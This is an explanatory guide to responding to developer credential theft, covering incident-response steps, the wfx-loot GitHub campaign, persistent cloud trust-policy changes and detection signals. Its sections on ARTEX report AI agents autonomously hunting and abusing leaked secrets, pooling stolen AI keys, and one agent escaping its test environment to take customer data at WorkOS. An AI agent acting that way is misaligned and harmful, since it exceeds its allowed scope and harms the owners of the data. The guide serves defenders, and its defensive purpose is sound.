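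Anthropic gives its customers similar advice. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), its documentation for managed agents states that a model's behaviour is not a security control and advises developers to restrict network access to the destinations the agent needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares the goal of an always harmless model to that of always harmless software, which decades of security work have shown to be insufficient protection. It recommends starting from a realistic account of what an attacker can do. If Ines's agent needs another token, she should choose the narrowest one that still does the job, on the assumption that a stranger will one day control the agent.

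## Detecting a theft and replacing what was stolen

Ines may first hear of a theft from someone else. Suppose she reads at 9:40 one morning that a package her employer's web service uses steals credentials, and her terminal shows that she installed the malicious version at 9:10. She might at first want to uninstall it and carry on.

Uninstalling the package deletes its files, but the thief probably already has copies of Ines's credentials. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, reports that in the attack on the @antv packages, developers who cancelled the installation still lost credentials if the install script had already started. Trent also describes malware variants that planted fake programs or added the attacker's SSH key, which stay on the machine after the package is removed. A thief can also use a stolen token to create new access to Ines's accounts, and she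 can't remove that access by cleaning her laptop.

### The response in order

1. **Isolate the machine or job.** Ines disconnects the laptop from the network and switches it off. If a build job ran the package, she cancels the job and disables its workflow. She also phones her employer's cloud administrator, who has to revoke some of the credentials on her list.
2. **Preserve evidence.** She leaves the laptop off until somebody can copy its disk. This loses whatever was in memory, which a company's investigators may want. A virtual machine is easier, because pausing it keeps both. For a build job, she downloads the log and the workflow file at once, since a thief who can write to the repository can delete them.
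3. **Work out what the process could read.** Her inventory has a column for this. She counts every credential that "any program Ines starts" can read as stolen, including those in her agent's saved permissions and transcripts. For a build job, she counts every secret used on the same server, even in a later step.
4. **Revoke and replace credentials from a clean machine.** She borrows a computer that never ran the package, because malware on her own could steal the new credentials as she created them. She starts with the npm token, then the GitHub token, the cloud key and the AI provider key. She also ends all her browser sessions.
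5. **Remove access the thief created.** She looks for npm releases and maintainers she doesn't recognise, and for unfamiliar SSH keys, connected apps, branches and workflow files on GitHub. The administrator checks for new keys, roles and rules in the cloud accounts.
6. **Rebuild.** She reinstalls the operating system and restores her documents from a backup, but not her settings folders, which may contain a planted start-up command or agent instruction. She clones her repositories again and reviews them before opening them. A build server gets a fresh image and an empty cache. Only then does she put the new credentials in place.

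Steps 1 to 4 should take minutes, so she makes only a quick list in step 3 and leaves the detailed examination for later. If she then finds another credential, she goes back to step 4.

A developer shouldn't wait for proof that a thief has a particular credential before replacing it. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that many files in the archive from the March theft have no company email address, server name or anything else that identifies their owner. So some victims may never get a warning.

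### Why isolation comes before revocation

Published advice conflicts on when to revoke credentials. Trent recommends revoking them before any deep investigation. Mishcon de Reya recommends removing the malware's hidden parts first, because the Tensorlake malware could keep checking a stolen GitHub token and, under certain conditions, wipe the home directory once the owner revoked it.

Finding every hidden part of a piece of malware can take hours, so a developer who waits until the laptop is clean to revoke her credentials can give the thief most of a day to use them. In the Stony Brook experiment with decoy keys, somebody used the typical Amazon key in under a minute. But if she revokes the credentials first, while the laptop is still running, she may lose her files and much of the evidence.

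Isolating the laptop solves this because the malware runs there and can't check with GitHub whether the token still works without a network connection. Another version of the program might treat a lost connection as a revoked token, so Ines also switches the laptop off. If it is off at 9:42, she can revoke the GitHub token from a colleague's computer at 9:45, and somebody can look for the malware later on a copy of the disk.

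This protects only the machines she has isolated. If her desktop also has the token and ran the package, revoking the token could wipe the desktop. A team may also be unable to reach an infected laptop, for example because its owner is on a plane. If the token on that laptop can publish packages or change production systems, the team should probably revoke it anyway, because the owner can restore a wiped home directory from a recent backup, but nobody can recall a malicious release from people who have already installed it.

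### How quickly attackers find and use a key

Attackers can use a leaked key without any malware. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes real attacks in which AI agents searched GitHub for application secrets, which programs use to sign in to other services. Five minutes after starting its search, one agent had found a secret, signed in as the application and begun taking data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for keys and passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* adds that some of the agent's first requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but the agent corrected the version and got in about 28 seconds later without human help.

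Microsoft's report concerns ARTEX, an open-source security testing program that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* points out that Microsoft attributed the five-minute case to agentic software in general, not specifically to ARTEX, although other accounts treat it as an ARTEX attack.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that five minutes is the time in one observed case, not an average. That time is also measured from the start of the search, and the secret may have been public for months before then, so the case doesn't show how long a developer has after leaking a secret.

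GitGuardian tested the search for credentials in a controlled experiment. It put nine credentials in the settings files, old commits and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository, then pointed a version of ARTEX with no secret scanner at the repository. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. The credentials it found included an Amazon key that GitGuardian had added in one commit and deleted in the next.

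The model declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only whether it could find them. GitGuardian sells secret detection and so has an interest in the result, but the result is easy to believe because the agent needed only Git and an ordinary text search. If Ines commits a key by mistake, she should revoke it before cleaning up the repository.

### The wfx-loot campaign

In November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to steal secrets from build jobs, then removed most of the traces. Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot, after the attacker's labels. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* dates its start to about 12:45 UTC on November 10.

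| Stage | What the attacker did | What an owner could see |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Opened a harmless pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" to test whether the stolen token could write to the repository | The pull request |
| Attack | Added a script of about 1,500 lines to a build job | A commit with a dull title such as "ci: refresh build cache" |
| Theft | Collected the job's secrets, sent them out and used them to enter cloud accounts | Sign-ins, new keys and changed rules in the cloud logs |
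| Clean-up, within a minute | Reversed the change and deleted the job's record and logs | Often only a skipped number in the list of past runs |

Aikido counted 4,837 stolen accounts and found probes in 61,764 repositories. Of the probes, 10,431 went to repositories that the account holder could write to but didn't own, according to Help Net Security. One employee's stolen token could therefore make their employer a target.

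TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that the script ran and took credentials in at least 1,835 repositories, about 3% of those the attacker had probed. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives later counts of about 66,500 probes and 1,970 confirmed thefts. These counts cover only what researchers could see in public. The script also had settings for private repositories, so the real total may be higher.

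The probe was the owners' best chance to notice the theft. It did no damage, but it alone showed that the attacker held a working token for the account that opened it. When Aikido counted, 92% of the probes were still open, which suggests that most owners had not noticed them or understood what they were.

If Ines saw such a pull request from a colleague's account, she should phone the colleague. The colleague would then have to find out which token the attacker held. StepSecurity traced some of the tokens to Fly.io, a hosting company. GitHub had issued them to Fly.io's app when users connected their accounts, so they would not have been in those users' lists of tokens they had created. The colleague should therefore review connected apps as well.

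Finding no trace of wfx-loot is weak evidence of safety, because the script sent stolen data straight to the attacker's servers and left no copy on GitHub. If a build job ran the script, the owner should replace every secret that the repository's jobs could reach.

### Cloud rules that survive new tokens

Replacing those secrets would not have been enough for some victims, because the script could also change who was allowed into their cloud accounts.

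In Amazon's cloud, a role is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time, and a trust policy specifies who may take on the role. The policy for her employer's deployment role might accept only build jobs from the web service's repository. As in trusted publishing, the job presents a signed statement from GitHub and receives temporary credentials if the statement matches the policy. The policy contains no password or key.

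The wfx-loot script could rewrite a role's trust policy to accept any Amazon account. The attacker could then take on the role from their own account, using credentials that the victim had never issued and so couldn't revoke. In Microsoft's cloud, Azure, the script added federated credentials to applications. A federated credential is a rule that makes Azure accept signed statements from a particular outside source. The added rules let build jobs in the compromised repository sign in to Azure, so anyone who could still start a job there could have signed in even after the owner had replaced every token.

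To find such changes, the administrator reads the trust policy of every role and looks for one that accepts any account, an unfamiliar account number, or a repository or branch that should not be deploying anything. In Azure, the administrator reads the list of federated credentials for each application. Both checks are much quicker if the company keeps a reviewed copy of its cloud settings to compare with the live ones.

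Activity logs show when a rule changed and which identity changed it. CloudTrail, Amazon's log, records a change to a trust policy as `UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` and a new permanent key as `CreateAccessKey`. The administrator should search the logs from the earliest date the theft could have happened, in every cloud account that the affected build jobs could reach. Correcting a policy doesn't end sessions that have already begun, so the administrator has to cancel those too.

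After the August 2025 attack on Nx, a group used one developer's stolen token to gain administrator access to a company's Amazon cloud in less than 72 hours. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes how the group, which Google tracks as UNC6426, began exploring the company's GitHub account two days after malware took the token. The group extracted a service account's credentials from the build system and used them to get a deployment role in Amazon's cloud. That role could create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights. The group then copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

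Narrower permissions can prevent this step. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder who tried to add new credentials to an application's identity to keep access after losing the stolen user accounts. The attempt failed because the intruder lacked the necessary permissions. Similarly, if a deployment role can't create roles or edit trust policies, a thief can't use its stolen credentials to do so.

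Planted files can also remain after a clean-up. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put the script into workflow files left over from the GhostAction campaign.

### Warning signs and their limits

In this example, Ines learned of the theft from a public warning half an hour after the installation. Several other signs can reveal a theft sooner, or reveal one that nobody has announced.

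#### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a canary, looks like a real key but gives no access to anything, and its owner gets an alert if anyone tries to use it. As in her test repository, Ines should use a different decoy in each place, such as a project's `.env` file and her home folder.

In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, the security company Tracebit reports that it ran ARTEX 59 times in Amazon's cloud and that every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and ran these tests itself, but real thieves have tried to use decoys too. The outsider who searched Together AI's stolen prompts tried five keys, all of them decoys.

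An alert after five minutes would have arrived at about the time the agent in Microsoft's case began taking data, so Ines may learn of a theft from a decoy only after she has lost something. She will get no alert if the thief keeps the keys to sell later or uses a real one first. A scanner that tests whether keys work can also set off a false alarm, so she should note where her decoys are before running one.

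#### Spending alerts

Spending alerts can help detect the theft of AI and cloud keys. The thief in the METR case spent for three weeks before anyone noticed. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon observed in October and November 2026, in which ARTEX agents stole AI keys, checked that they worked and pooled them to pay for the search for more. Spreading the cost over many keys could keep the charges on each one below its alert threshold, so a low threshold is better. Spending alerts can't detect the misuse of an npm token, because publishing a malicious release costs nothing.

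#### Unusual sign-ins

Attacks by today's AI agents are often easy to see in sign-in records. In one attempt to guess Microsoft 365 passwords, a group using ARTEX caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may be harder to detect.

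An alert for failed sign-ins won't catch a thief who has a valid key, because the first sign-in succeeds and looks like the application doing its normal work. A sign-in from an unfamiliar address, or the sudden use of a build key to list every database, is a better clue.

Someone also has to monitor systems for signs of theft. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from an internal sales application at WorkOS, a platform for developers. WorkOS acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the agent's requests.

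#### Gaps in build history

GitHub numbers each workflow's runs in order, so a deleted run leaves a gap. A missing number is worth asking about, but the cloud logs are better evidence. A colleague may have deleted the run for an innocent reason, and if the attacker added a new workflow, it may have no earlier runs to make a gap noticeable.

In the Gheist campaign, the attackers deleted their build jobs' records within seconds. Amazon's CloudTrail logs still showed the victims' jobs taking on Amazon roles from branches the attackers had created, according to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026). The attackers couldn't delete those entries with a GitHub token. The logs show the branch name only for jobs that sign in to the cloud with a signed statement from GitHub, not for jobs that use a stored key.

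### Automatic revocation and manual replacement

Some providers automatically revoke a key when a scanner finds it in public code, and a company can set up the same response for its own alerts. Automatic revocation is faster than a person and works at night. People also forget to revoke keys. LiteLLM's team listed a leaked master key for revocation in May, but an attacker used it in October.

The drawback of automatic revocation is that it can disable a key that a working service still needs. If the web service uses that key to reach its database, the service stops for every customer, perhaps at three in the morning and with an error message that doesn't mention the key. A false alarm causes the same outage for no benefit. Automatic revocation can also happen too early in the response. If a program cancels a GitHub token while an infected laptop is still running, it could trigger the wipe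 that Ines avoided by switching hers off.

A person replacing a credential manually can avoid the outage by keeping the old and new credentials valid together for a while. Suppose the administrator creates a second database account at 9:45, moves three programs over to it by 10:05 and then disables the old one. Customers notice nothing, but the thief has had the old password for 55 minutes, compared with 35 if the administrator had disabled it at once. Manual replacement can still cause an outage, usually because nobody remembered another program that used the old password. But waiting too long to disable a stolen credential may lead to a worse outage, as it did for the company whose production servers UNC6426 shut down.

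Ines and the administrator can decide in advance which approach suits each credential, and add the answer to her inventory:

| Credential | What stops if it is revoked at once | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| npm token | Ines's next release | Automatic |
| AI provider key for her agents | The agents, until they have a new key | Automatic |
| Deployment key | New deployments, while the running service continues | Automatic |
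| GitHub token on her laptop | Her own work, until she signs in again | By hand, within minutes, after isolating the laptop |
| Database password of the live service | The service, for every customer | By hand, with a prepared script |

While replacing the database password, the administrator could also limit the damage by setting the database to accept connections only from the service's own servers. Rehearsing the change on the test system would show how long the script takes and whether any forgotten program still uses the old password.

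A thief may use the key before even the fastest of these responses. Whoever revokes the key should then read the logs from 9:10 onward, when the malware first ran, and look for anything the thief created with the stolen identity, such as a new account, key or role.
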